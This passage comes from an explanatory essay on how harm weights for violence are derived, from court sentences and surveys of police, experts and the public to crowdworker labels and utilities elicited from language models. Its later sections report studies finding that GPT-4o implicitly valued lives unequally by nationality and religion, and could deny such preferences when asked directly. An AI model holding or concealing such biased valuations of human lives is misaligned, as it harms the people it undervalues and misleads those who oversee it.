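| Midpoint of minimum and maximum | 5,110 | 365 | 14 |
| Maximum sentence in law | 6,570 | 730 | 9 |

Each of these sources arguably represents Swedish law, yet the number of assaults that equal one murder ranges from 9 to 261 depending on which is used. Kärrholm and colleagues chose the average of actual sentences. They ruled out minimum sentences because more than half of the offences they compared had the same minimum, and maximum sentences because a typical assault would then count for about a tenth of a murder, which did not seem defensible to them. They also wanted weights far enough apart for police maps to show clearly where the most harmful crimes happen.

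These are sensible reasons for choosing a policing tool. But the researchers already had an idea of how far apart murder and assault should be, and they rejected sources that did not fit it. The designer of the conscience formula worked in much the same way, but Kärrholm and colleagues had much less freedom because they had to pick from numbers that a legislature or the courts had produced for another purpose.

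The judges' estimates show that close agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Five judges gave the verdict they would expect for 118 kinds of violent offence in public places, and the correlations between their answers ranged from 0.966 to 0.994. Yet their figure for murder was 62% higher than the average sentence that Swedish courts imposed. Kärrholm and colleagues suspect that the judges underestimated how often mitigating circumstances shorten a sentence. If so, the judges made much the same mistake, which comparing their answers with one another would not reveal.

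Two official measures, Canada's Crime Severity Index and the Crime Severity Score for England and Wales, are also based on average sentences. These averages reflect what courts do in practice, but they depend partly on facts about offenders that have nothing to do with harm. According to Sherman, 90% of sentences in England and Wales go to people with previous convictions, and a record makes a sentence longer. The score for England and Wales gives sexual assaults on children different weights depending on the child's sex, because judges' sentences differ that way. Sherman is promoting a rival index, but the criticism is fair and also applies to the Swedish choice. In Swedish statistics, first offenders cannot be separated out, and when a court sentences someone for several crimes together, the whole sentence counts towards the most serious one.

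Court-based weights are hardest to justify when they are used in another country. In 2021 Eleanor Neyroud, one of the creators of the Cambridge index, matched offences in the Indian Penal Code, then India's main criminal statute, to their closest English counterparts and gave them the English weights. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *An All-India Cambridge Crime Harm Index* calls the matches remarkably close for many of the most harmful crimes, but not perfect. Some offences are bound to be difficult to match, such as dowry death, in which a bride dies after harassment over dowry. Indian law makes this a separate crime, and English law has no equivalent.

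Even a perfect match would fail the democratic test that the index's creators set, because no Indian institution chose the numbers. The centre accepts this and offers the weights as a temporary substitute for an index that reflects Indian values or institutions. Desikachar (1994), in *Measurement of Crime*, had already proposed weighting Indian crimes by the punishments in the Indian Penal Code. Those weights would have reflected Indian judgements, although, as the Swedish comparison shows, someone would still have had to choose which of the punishments to use.

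### Police officers and the public

Some police forces want weights that reflect how people experience crime, which court sentences may not do. The Queensland Police Service in Australia commissioned an index based on how 2,000 residents and 1,138 of its own staff rated the harm caused by 33 broad types of crime. Police raters see the effects of violence every week. But according to Kärrholm and colleagues, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe has argued that police should have no part in setting harm weights, because a government may use the index to measure how well they perform.

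How much this matters depends on whether police and public disagree. A 1985 British study by Levi and Jones, described by Ransley and Murphy, compared the views of 960 members of the public with those of 368 police officers. They largely agreed about violent offences and theft, but the public took burglary, fraud and "victimless" crimes more seriously. In *A Comparison of Public and Police Perceptions of the Seriousness of Crime*, Visschers and Paoli (2025) surveyed 2,528 residents and 396 police officers in Flanders, Belgium. The two groups' ratings were similar but not identical. Both considered harm and wrongness but weighted them differently.

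For violence, a designer who asked police officers instead of the public would probably get much the same ranking. But the two groups reach their ratings differently, so they could still disagree about unusual cases. If one group cares more about wrongness and the other more about harm, they may agree about an ordinary mugging, which rates high on both, but disagree about a careless act that kills someone.

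### Experts on civilian deaths in war

Under the principle of proportionality in international humanitarian law, an army may attack a military target even if civilians will die, provided that the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The law does not define "excessive". A program that selected targets would need an exchange rate between civilian lives and military gains, and the obvious people to ask for one seem to be lawyers, ethicists and officers.

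De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested agreement among 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) describe the design in detail in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*. Participants read about a country defending itself against an unjustified invasion. The defending army could attack the enemy's main headquarters or, in a second scenario, a fairly small air base. Both targets were close to a densely populated area, and there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage.

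People who accepted that the target was legitimate then chose one of four answers. They could say that the army could attack only if no civilians would die, that it could attack almost regardless of how many would die, or that it could attack if no more than a certain number would die, which they had to name. They could also say that they could not give a reasoned answer. The researchers also varied details that should make no difference, such as the order of the two scenarios and whether the attack had already happened.

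The academics and officers mostly avoided the two extreme answers, which suggests that they understood the principle. On average, those who named figures for both targets accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the principle requires. The public did neither reliably. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment by Sulitzeanu-Kenan and two co-authors, likewise found that 331 lawyers and legal academics responded to relevant facts when they judged the proportionality of targeted killings.

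The experts who named a maximum number of civilian deaths gave widely different answers. The table shows the median, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| Group | Headquarters | Air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

About a quarter of these academics would allow no more than 50 deaths in an attack on the headquarters, and another quarter would allow 500 or more. A few very large answers make the means useless. The officers' mean for the headquarters was 11,448, while their median was 50. A designer who used that mean in a program would let it kill more than 11,000 civilians in one attack, though half of the officers who gave a number would have allowed no more than 50. Only 66 of the 289 academics gave a figure for the headquarters, so even the academics'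 median comes from a minority of them.

The spread had little to do with professional background. Lawyers and philosophers gave similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience. Nationality mattered more. American academics and officers accepted more deaths than those from other countries and agreed less among themselves. Statman and colleagues measured disagreement by dividing the width of the middle half of the answers by the median. For the headquarters, this ratio was 1.15 among the non-American academics and 5.43 among the American officers. They suggest that part of the difference is psychological, since people become less sensitive to quantities as numbers grow. Even within one nationality, no group of experts met the researchers' modest standard of a middle half no wider than the median.

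Mordechai Kremnitzer, one of two Israeli legal scholars who replied to the study, attributed the disagreement to the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral intuitions and different estimates of the military advantage. The different estimates matter a great deal to anyone trying to extract a weight from the answers. Suppose two officers both accept one civilian death for every two of their own people saved. If one expects the attack to save 100 people and the other expects it to save 1,000, the first will accept 50 civilian deaths and the second 500. The scenarios did not specify how many lives the attack would save, so the spread in the answers may be larger than the disagreement about weights.

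Kremnitzer proposes expressing the military advantage in lives wherever possible, then asking whether we would accept the same attack if the enemy made it on our own civilians. Repeating the experiment with a stated number of lives saved would show how much of the disagreement is moral. Until someone does that, there is no good reason to assume that the non-moral part is small. Sulitzeanu-Kenan described the missing number as a coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*.

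Amichai Cohen objected to looking for a number at all. In his view, the drafters of the rule left it vague on purpose, and it protects civilians mainly by requiring commanders to gather intelligence, plan to reduce the danger, warn people where they can and investigate afterwards. He pointed out that in the few cases where international courts had convicted someone of breaking the rule, the accused had failed to take precautions. No court had convicted anyone merely because the number of deaths was too high. If Cohen is right, a program with a single exchange rate would apply a different rule from the legal one.

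Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman did not want to abandon proportionality. They argued that experts can still recognise extreme cases, and that in doubtful ones an army might hold back unless its country's existence is at stake. In a later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, they nevertheless concluded that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. A designer could therefore use expert answers to support a rule against plainly excessive attacks, but not to set a precise weight for the many cases between the extremes.

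The Swedish judges agreed with one another far more closely than the experts on war did, probably in part because judges share a penal code and pass sentences regularly, while experts on proportionality have almost no decided cases to learn from. Kremnitzer suggested that mock trials might fill the gap. They might well bring the experts' numbers closer together, but that agreement could be a shared habit and no more correct than the Swedish judges' estimate for murder.

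An army can set a figure by order. According to JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025), the Israeli military loosened its rules immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and let mid-level commanders order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. In the experiment, about a quarter of the officers who named a figure for the air base would have accepted at most 20 deaths to destroy it.

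## Numbers learned from paid raters and from text

An officer who may risk 20 civilian deaths in a strike is using a figure that somebody wrote down. A model trained on labelled examples can score violence without such a figure, including acts that no rater saw.

Suppose 95 of 100 raters tell a developer that it is wrong to punch a stranger, and only 20 say it is wrong to punch an attacker. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn a description into an output, until the model gives probabilities close to 0.95 and 0.20. (Engineers also call these parameters weights, but no single one is the weight of an act.) In a common design, the model computes a score for each act and a formula converts the score into a probability. The scores that produce 0.95 and 0.20 are ln(95/5), or about 2.9, and ln(20/80), or about −1.4, and nobody chose either number. If the model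 has learned how much "stranger" and "attacker" matter, it can also score a kick.

Like Thurstone's distances, these scores depend on how much raters agree, but Thurstone's students had to say which of two offences was worse, while these raters judge each act separately. If 99 of 100 raters say that slapping a waiter is wrong, and 99 say the same about killing one, both acts score 4.6. A program that added up such scores would choose to prevent two slaps rather than one killing.

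The Moral Choice Machine, an early project from researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, scored acts without raters. Developed around 2019, it used software that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that people use in similar ways. The researchers took a question, such as whether one should kill people, and measured how close its list was to those for an affirmative answer and a negative one. The difference between the two measurements was the act's moral score. In effect, the score reflected the judgements of everyone who had written the text the software learned from, although nobody had asked them about the act.

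### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained a language model, Delphi, to predict how people in the United States judge everyday situations. Its training set holds 1.7 million judgements from four existing collections. The raters were mostly educated, white Americans who did small online tasks for pay. The number of separate human decisions must be smaller than 1.7 million, because software created many of the items by rewording others. For example, it added a negated version of the rule that it is kind to protect other people's feelings, with the opposite answer.

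Delphi classes an act as good, bad or a matter of discretion, and adds a short phrase. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 situations that were not in its training data, and its answers matched crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, matched them 79.5% of the time without being given any examples.

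The average hides some bad mistakes. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi makes errors people rarely make, such as on the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs". The query combines something terrible with something good in a way that hardly ever comes up in everyday life, so the training data offer little guidance. A system that compares violent outcomes would meet such combinations all the time.

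Delphi also learned prejudices. The researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the 8,094 statements, and about 6% of those that described people by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the rejections fell to 0.2%, so some of the earlier errors may describe how the world treats poor people. But a program that reads Delphi's output can't tell whether a rejection is a description or a moral judgement. Delphi was also unreliable about other cultures. For example, it labelled eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there find it offensive.

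Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised the whole approach in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argued that a system that answers "it's wrong" is passing a moral judgement, whatever its makers intended, and that collecting crowdworkers' opinions does not make the result ethical. Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi describes what its raters think and does not prescribe a moral truth. They released the data without endorsing the judgements in it, and say Delphi is not ready to be an authority on anyone's daily decisions. They also argue that researchers' own values influence a system less when it learns from many people's examples than when the researchers write its rules.

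The defence is sound when someone uses Delphi to study its raters, but weaker when Delphi controls other software. Jiang and colleagues list several such uses as benefits, including steering the characters in a text-based game away from harmful actions and making chatbots safer. In those uses the prediction works as a rule, even though it only describes the opinions of some Americans.

Jiang and colleagues accept that popular judgement needs correcting. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to find moral principles by studying people's judgements of cases, and who later argued that principles must also correct those judgements. In one version of Delphi, they added explicit rules that they had chosen themselves, such as "do not kill", and a procedure for settling conflicts between the rules and the learned answers. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on a set of provocative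 queries, where correction was most needed, and fell by 2.0 on ordinary ones.

### Where raters disagree

A label of "wrong" doesn't show whether another rater would have said "fine". Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) kept every rating in *PLURIHARMS* and chose cases that would divide people. The cases are requests to an AI assistant, so the ratings measure how harmful an answer would be, not how bad a violent act is.

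The researchers started with 5,692 existing test requests and had a language model write eleven versions of each, from harmless to clearly dangerous. In one series, the user starts by asking about the legal steps for buying a gun in the US. Halfway along, the user has heard about private sales with no questions asked and wonders whether they are really untraceable. By the end, the user is demanding a guide to smuggling guns. Other models tagged the 62,612 versions with the harms they might lead to and the values they involved. A search program then selected 150 versions, aiming to take 64% from the three middle levels and 2% from the two extremes, with a wide mix of harms and values.

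The raters came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and all lived in the United States. Each of the 100 raters scored all 150 requests from 0 to 100, for a total of 15,000 ratings. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children across borders marked the top. The raters also answered questions about their background, moral values, empathy and knowledge of AI.

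Average ratings rose with the level of harm the language model had aimed for (correlation 0.59). Ratings varied most from just below the middle of the range to fairly near the top. Raters were split, for example, on a request for the tools or objects that the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. That request could come from a worried parent or from someone in danger.

A prediction test gives some idea of how much individuals differed. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's scores for 100 requests and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average scores instead and 39 for random guesses. Some of the error comes from the model, but a single number for each request fits many people badly.

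The raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while the content of the requests explained 27%. People who had seen more abuse online, or who used social media more, gave higher ratings. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not predict ratings on their own. Li and colleagues point out that the design limits what traits can explain, since most of the variation is between requests. Even so, a developer who balanced a panel by age, sex and ethnicity would capture only a small part of the disagreement among these raters. The raters were all Americans working in English, so the study cannot show how much nationality matters.

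The instructions given to raters also affect the labels. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people judge AI-generated images and found that the guidelines influenced which images they flagged and how they justified their choices. Raters also thought that images would harm other people more than themselves, so a developer who asks "how harmful do you find this?" will get lower numbers than one who asks about harm to others. For a picture of a sleeping man covered in red paint, 28 raters ticked violence as the reason for harm and 4 ticked "not harmful". Some raters explained that the paint looked like blood. A model trained only on the ticks would learn that the picture is violent but would not receive this explanation.

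### A check on five levels

Agreement is much higher when the acts are clear-cut and the scale is coarse. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues collected 229 short descriptions of people's acts. A language model rated each act on a five-level scale from −2 (extreme wrongdoing or grave crime) to +2 (exceptional, often self-sacrificing virtue). Three people then rated the same acts from written instructions, without seeing the model's answers.

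The model's level matched the middle human rating for 207 acts and was within one level for 228. Their agreement was 0.969 on weighted kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalises each miss by the square of its size, so a miss of one level counts a sixteenth as much as a miss of four. The three people agreed with one another about as well, at 0.948 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

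A model can evidently replace these three raters for sorting acts into five groups, but that does not make its ratings suitable as weights for violence. The lowest level covers all grave crimes, so a savage beating and a massacre could both get −2, and the steps between levels need not be equal. Agreement is also high partly because the acts vary so widely, and few people would confuse heroism with a serious crime. PluriHarms, by contrast, deliberately left out most of the easy cases.

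Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ten leading models judge a person by adding up that person's acts. The models repeatedly chose which of two people was morally better, and the researchers converted the choices into chess-style Elo ratings. The summed ratings of two acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of people who had done both. But people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong rated 35 points higher than people with two minor virtues, although the sums were nearly equal. Under the standard Elo formula, a 35-point lead means being chosen in about 55% of comparisons.

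Zhang and colleagues gave 25 people five choices of this kind, and their answers were divided. In each choice, all ten models favoured the same person. This difference is more worrying for anyone who wants to replace raters with models, because a panel of those models would have shown a consensus that the people did not have.

### How to compute an exchange rate between lives

*Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, derives a value for a life from a model's choices. None of the models discussed so far has assigned one. The researchers gave a model two outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country from a terminal illness, or some number from another. They asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and accepted only "A" or "B". They asked repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, because a model with no preference may pick "A" every time.

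A version of Thurstone's model then converts the choices into a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of people:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

Here *N* is the number of people saved. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so *b* is the utility of saving one person. The coefficient *a* controls how much the utility rises as *N* grows. The exchange rate is the number of people from one country whose rescue has the same utility as saving one person from the other.

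Suppose the fit gives *a* = 0.5 for both the United States and Japan, with *b* = 1.00 for the United States and 2.15 for Japan. (These figures are invented for illustration.) Saving one Japanese person has a utility of 2.15. To find how many Americans match it, we solve

0.5·ln(N) + 1.00 = 2.15

ln(N) = 1.15 / 0.5 = 2.3

N = e^2.3 ≈ 10

By this calculation, ten American lives equal one Japanese life. The calculation divides differences between utilities by the slope *a*, so moving the zero or stretching the scale does not change the answer. Dividing one Thurstone score by another would wrongly make the answer depend on where the zero is set.

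But the rate depends on the slope as much as on the difference between the countries. If *a* were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the same gap of 1.15 would give a rate of about 3. With a slope of 0.5, going from one American saved to ten also adds 1.15 (0.5 × 2.3). If each utility has a spread of 1, a gap of 1.15 means that the model picks one Japanese person over one American 79% of the time, and ten Americans over one American equally often. The rate of 10 to 1 therefore comes partly from a weak response to numbers, which can make the favouritism look stronger than it is. The American public's ratings of bombings in 1977 also depended only weakly on the number of deaths.

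If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the number of lives. With *a* = 0.4 for Japan and the other figures unchanged, one Japanese life still equals 10 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives equal only about 400. *Utility Engineering* combines comparisons in both directions to get one figure per pair, and leaves out cases where the curve fits poorly.

### What GPT-4o's choices implied, and the objections

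The researchers applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. *Utility Engineering* reports that the model would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. American lives also ranked well below Chinese lives, which ranked below Pakistani ones. In a comparison by religion, about ten Christian lives equalled one atheist life in value. The researchers note that asking the model directly may produce a denial of any such preference.

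The researchers also asked the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long programming tasks. The utilities stayed highly correlated, which is good evidence that the model was not answering at random. It is weaker evidence for the size of the rates, because the final step in calculating them is exponential. In the worked example, a shift of 0.2 in the gap between the two countries would change the rate by a factor of about 1.5 but barely affect the correlation across hundreds of outcomes.

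Critics' first objection was that the question asks which state of the world the model prefers, without indicating that the model's answer will save anybody. A reader could take the two options as news. News that doctors had cured an American of malaria would be surprising and might suggest an outbreak in the United States, while news of a cure in Nigeria would not, so someone who valued both lives equally could prefer the Nigerian news. Mazeika replied that the experiment specified only a terminal illness, which people suffer from everywhere, and that the wording stated they would otherwise die. That answers the malaria example fairly well, but not the broader worry about how the model understood the question.

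A better test is to change the question, as one critic did by rerunning the published code with options that stated who would die as well as who would be saved. If the model had interpreted the original question as the researchers meant it, the new wording should have made no difference. Instead, GPT-4o and a smaller version of it showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions, although the rates were still not exactly 1. The ranking may be a real feature of the model, but a designer has no reason to assume that the figure of 10 is.

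The rates also depend on whether the model can reason before it answers. In the original method, the model had to answer with a single letter. Mazeika later said, without giving figures, that the rates moved much closer to 1 when the model could reason first, and compared the two results to quick and considered human judgement. The published rates are a poor guide to a system that reasons before it recommends whom to rescue, though quick answers would still matter in a system that had to respond without deliberating.

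However, reasoning does not make a model's values stable. Trhlik and colleagues let five models reason before choosing, and their choices still changed with the surrounding task. The 50 outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions. The overall ranking stayed similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the ranking of outcomes concerning human life was among the least stable. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

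The factor of 2.47 that Trhlik and colleagues report for shifting exchange rates is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 10 to 1, because they divide one outcome's utility by another's, after setting the utility of "no change" to zero, whereas *Utility Engineering* solves for a number of people. Trhlik and colleagues also give a more concrete comparison with money. The value of the typical outcome involving a life, relative to a large cash payment, was nearly twice as high in one setting as in another.

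It is also doubtful that such utilities drive what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to outcomes such as saving 60 people from a given country, then compared the quality of work linked to high-utility and low-utility outcomes. Judges who did not know which was which found the high-utility work no better. The gaps in utility were large, averaging 2.18, so a lack of contrast does not explain the result. One of the study's rankings also puts saving 1,000 Christians first among the religious groups, whereas GPT-4o's choices had put Christians far below atheists. A model might still favour some lives in a real emergency, which a test of work quality cannot rule out, but the result weakens the case for treating the rates as a guide to what a model would do.

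### Favour between countries

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* (2026) has newer rankings of countries, based on two questions: which country's growing influence the model would welcome more, and which country it trusts more to be a force for good in the world. Neither question mentions a death or a rescue, but readers could easily mistake the rankings for updated values placed on lives, especially since the data files are called "exchange rates".

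The dashboard covers models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each model compares every pair of countries in both orders, giving a brief reason before each choice, and a formula turns the wins into Elo ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one that the model picks the higher-ranked country. The ratings measure how often the model chooses one name over another, and they can't be converted into a rate between lives because they contain no number of people. Someone might trust Switzerland's government far more than North Korea's and still think that a North Korean child's life matters as much as a Swiss child's.

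### Whose values the numbers hold

Delphi's answers come closest to being traceable to identifiable people, the American crowdworkers who supplied the labels, but the raters were not the only influence. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on just 0.1% of the examples, so its underlying language model had probably already learned much of what it needed from text. The researchers also chose which collections to use, and later paid for corrections to Delphi's answers on subjects such as race and gender.

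Text is a plausible source of GPT-4o's exchange rates. *Utility Engineering* found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another even when different companies built them, and suggests that overlapping training text is the reason. Trhlik and colleagues also suspect the text, because the surrounding task affected models from the United States, France and China alike. This explanation also fits a later replication, which found very different values for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", though both phrases describe the same people. People who write "illegal aliens" tend to be more hostile to them, and a model that learned from their writing could reproduce the hostility without having any view about the people described.

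Neither study can separate the influence of the text from that of later training. After a model has learned from text, its developers train it further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, often using paid raters. The conclusions of both studies are based on models that had already been through this stage. Comparing the same model's exchange rates before and after this training would show how much it changed them.

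Developers can change such preferences. Mazeika and colleagues shifted a small model's choices by retraining it on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Developers therefore bear some responsibility for a rate like ten to one, even if the model learned it from text. No rater, author or engineer is known to have proposed that rate, but OpenAI released the model with it, whether or not anyone there had checked.

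## How far cultures agree on which violent acts are worst

Everyone in the 1977 crime survey and the PluriHarms study lived in the United States, and Delphi's raters were mostly American. A designer who used their numbers in Jakarta or Cairo would be assuming that people there would give similar ones. Criminologists have tested this assumption since the 1960s by asking people in different countries how serious various crimes are. They mostly ask about acts that nearly everyone considers wrong, so their results don't show how people judge wife-beating or corporal punishment, which some societies regard as justified.

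Two societies can rank violent acts in exactly the same order but disagree about how bad the acts are. For example, the two invented societies below put three acts in the same order but give killing very different numbers.

| Act | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Shove | 1 | 1 |
| Beating | 10 | 10 |
| Killing | 30 | 300 |

Suppose Society A treats a killing as 3 times as bad as a beating, while Society B treats it as 30 times as bad. A program that can prevent either one killing or ten beatings would prevent the beatings if it used A's weights, because a killing counts as only three beatings. If it used B's weights, it would prevent the killing.

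Most cross-cultural studies report a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation between the two columns above is 0.96, although the societies differ tenfold in how much worse they rate a killing than a beating. So a high correlation between two countries' scores is no reason to think a program could use one country's weights in the other.

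### The Philadelphia scale abroad

Sellin and Wolfgang expected their scale to hold in other Western countries, but warned that very different cultures might not fit it. They chose 14 of their offences for other researchers to use. According to Hsu's *Cultural and Sexual Differences on the Judgment of Criminal Offenses* (1973), Akman and Normandeau, who ran the Canadian test, divided the prediction into two claims. Both involve plotting a new country's scores against Philadelphia's on logarithmic paper, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The weaker claim is that the points will lie close to a straight line. The stronger claim is that the line will also have a slope of about 1, so that an act ten times as serious as another in Philadelphia is about ten times as serious in the new country. With a slope of 0.5, it would be only about three times as serious.

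The Canadian results supported both claims. A study of young offenders and non-offenders in Puerto Rico also broadly supported the scale. In Norway, male students judged 25 offences that American and Canadian students had already rated. They considered violent crimes the most serious, and their scores were closely associated with the North American ones. But the Norwegian scores generally varied more between offences than the American and Canadian scores did.

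Hsu knew of no earlier test in East Asia, and ran one in Taiwan in 1968. The raters were 239 male and 60 female students at National Taiwan University, 248 Taipei policemen, and judges from the city's district court. Hsu translated the offences into Chinese and adapted some. Because money went further in Taiwan, a theft of $5 became a theft of 50 yuan, not the 200 yuan it would have been at the official exchange rate. A motorcycle replaced the stolen car because few people there had cars. The table shows some of the students' scores.

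| Act | Philadelphia men | Taiwan men | Taiwan women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 449.2 | 130.4 | 96.4 |
| Rape | 186.3 | 66.7 | 108.2 |
| Injury that needs a hospital stay | 115.6 | 47.9 | 48.9 |
| Armed robbery of $5 | 86.3 | 67.5 | 56.7 |
| Injury that needs only a doctor | 69.2 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| Break-in and theft of $5 | 40.6 | 40.4 | 36.0 |
| Shove | 22.5 | 16.4 | 19.6 |

The correlation between the Philadelphia and Taiwanese men's scores was 0.95, but the slope was only 0.60, so an act ten times as serious as another in Philadelphia was about four times as serious in Taiwan. Killing scored 20 times as high as a shove in Philadelphia and 8 times as high in Taiwan. Taiwan's male students, policemen and judges agreed on how much worse one act was than another, as well as on the ranking, with slopes between 0.92 and 0.97. The difference from Philadelphia therefore probably doesn't depend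 on which Taiwanese men Hsu asked.

Despite the correlation of 0.95, the two groups also ranked some offences differently. The Philadelphia men considered an injury that needed a doctor much more serious than breaking into a building and taking $5, but the Taiwanese men thought the break-in was worse. The Taiwanese men also rated an armed robbery of $5 as more serious than an injury that put the victim in hospital, and very slightly more serious than rape.

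The Taiwanese women rated rape above killing, and their scores correlated at only 0.84 with the men's. Hsu suggested that the women were thinking of what happened to victims, since Chinese tradition had expected a raped woman to kill herself and treated her as a disgrace if she did not. This is plausible, but Hsu did not ask the women for their reasons, and 60 students can't represent a country. Canadian women scored killing above rape, at 154 to 92, but the gap was smaller than among Canadian men, who scored the two at 215 and 75. Most of the early replications used only male raters, so a designer who took weights from them would have missed a disagreement about one of the gravest acts on the list.

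### Killing in eight countries

In 1970 Normandeau compiled results from eight countries. Pease, Ireson and Thorpe (1975) reprinted his table in *Modified Crime Indices for Eight Countries* to criticise how he had used it. The scores below are multiples of each country's score for a one-dollar theft. The last column, which is not in the original, divides the score for killing by the score for an injury that needs hospital care.

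| Country | Killing | Rape | Hospital injury | Hospital injuries per killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 11 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Canada | 28 | 12 | 7 | 4.0 |
| England | 51 | 15 | 9 | 5.7 |
| Belgian Congo | 117 | 7 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Taiwan | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Indonesia | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Brazil | 15 | 8 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Mexico | 17 | 9 | 7 | 2.4 |

Killing came first in all eight countries. Rape came second in six, and tied with threatening someone with a weapon in Brazil. In the Belgian Congo (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), a theft of $5,000 came second. It scored 23, more than four times as much as an injury that put the victim in hospital. This may be partly because $5,000 bought more there. Pease and colleagues thought researchers should have converted the sums by purchasing power, as Hsu tried to do.

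Pease and colleagues showed that two countries that agree about killing will still get different scores for it if they disagree about the theft of a dollar. The bicycle theft caused trouble in the American survey for the same reason. The scores in the first column therefore don't show that people in the Belgian Congo took killing about 15 times as seriously as people in Taiwan.

The last column avoids this problem because the dollar theft cancels out. The gap is still tenfold, far too large to come from rounding the scores. A program using the Indonesian scores would prevent three hospital injuries rather than one killing, while a program using the Congolese scores would prevent one killing rather than 20 hospital injuries.

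The other main objection, which also affects the last column, is that some people use a wide range of numbers and others a narrow one, whatever they are rating. Stevens, who invented the method, thought these habits might average out within a culture, but Pease and colleagues knew of no evidence that they do so between cultures. They also doubted that raters everywhere pictured the same crime. The descriptions were deliberately short, so one reader might imagine a drunken fight and another an ambush.

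Pease and colleagues subtracted each country's median score and divided by the average distance from the median to remove differences in range. After that, the scores for killing ranged only from 5.2 in Taiwan to 12.8 in the Belgian Congo. The scores for rape were similar across all the countries except the Belgian Congo.

The adjustment makes sense if countries differ in range only because their people use numbers differently. But if Indonesians really think a killing is only about twice as bad as an injury that needs hospital care, the adjustment removes the fact a designer most needs to know. Pease and colleagues suggested that comparing ranks would be the least contentious approach. That is reasonable for criminology, but a program can't calculate from ranks alone how many injuries equal a death.

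### Whether the consensus is real

By the 1980s, criminologists regularly reported that different groups agreed about the seriousness of crime. Miethe (1984), in *Types of Consensus in Public Evaluations of Crime*, argued that these criminologists had not made clear how much agreement, or what kind, should count as a consensus. Their usual evidence was a correlation between two groups' average ratings of a long list of crimes, which can be high for reasons that have little to do with agreement on most of the list.

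A few extreme items can dominate a correlation. In Figlio's study of New Jersey inmates, the average ratings given by adult and juvenile offenders correlated at 0.962. When Miethe left out the assaults, the correlation fell to 0.59. The two groups agreed that the gravest assaults were far worse than everything else, but agreed much less about the other offences.

The other reason is that averaging cancels out differences between individuals. In Miethe's reanalysis of Rossi's Baltimore survey, the correlation between the average ratings of the 125 white and 75 black participants was 0.897. The average correlation was only 0.567 between one person's ratings and the overall average, and 0.31 between two people's ratings. A later study by Rossi and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.54, between an individual's ratings and the average, which means that the group's averages account for only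 about 29% of the variation in one person's ratings.

Individuals agreed no better on violence. Average ratings of 30 violent crimes from black and white raters correlated at 0.936 and did not differ significantly in level, which is stronger agreement than most of the foreign replications found. But the correlation between an individual's ratings of those crimes and the average was only 0.535. Race, sex, age, education and experience of crime together explained about 9% of the variation in ratings of a typical violent crime. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people within the same group, as it was among the PluriHarms raters.

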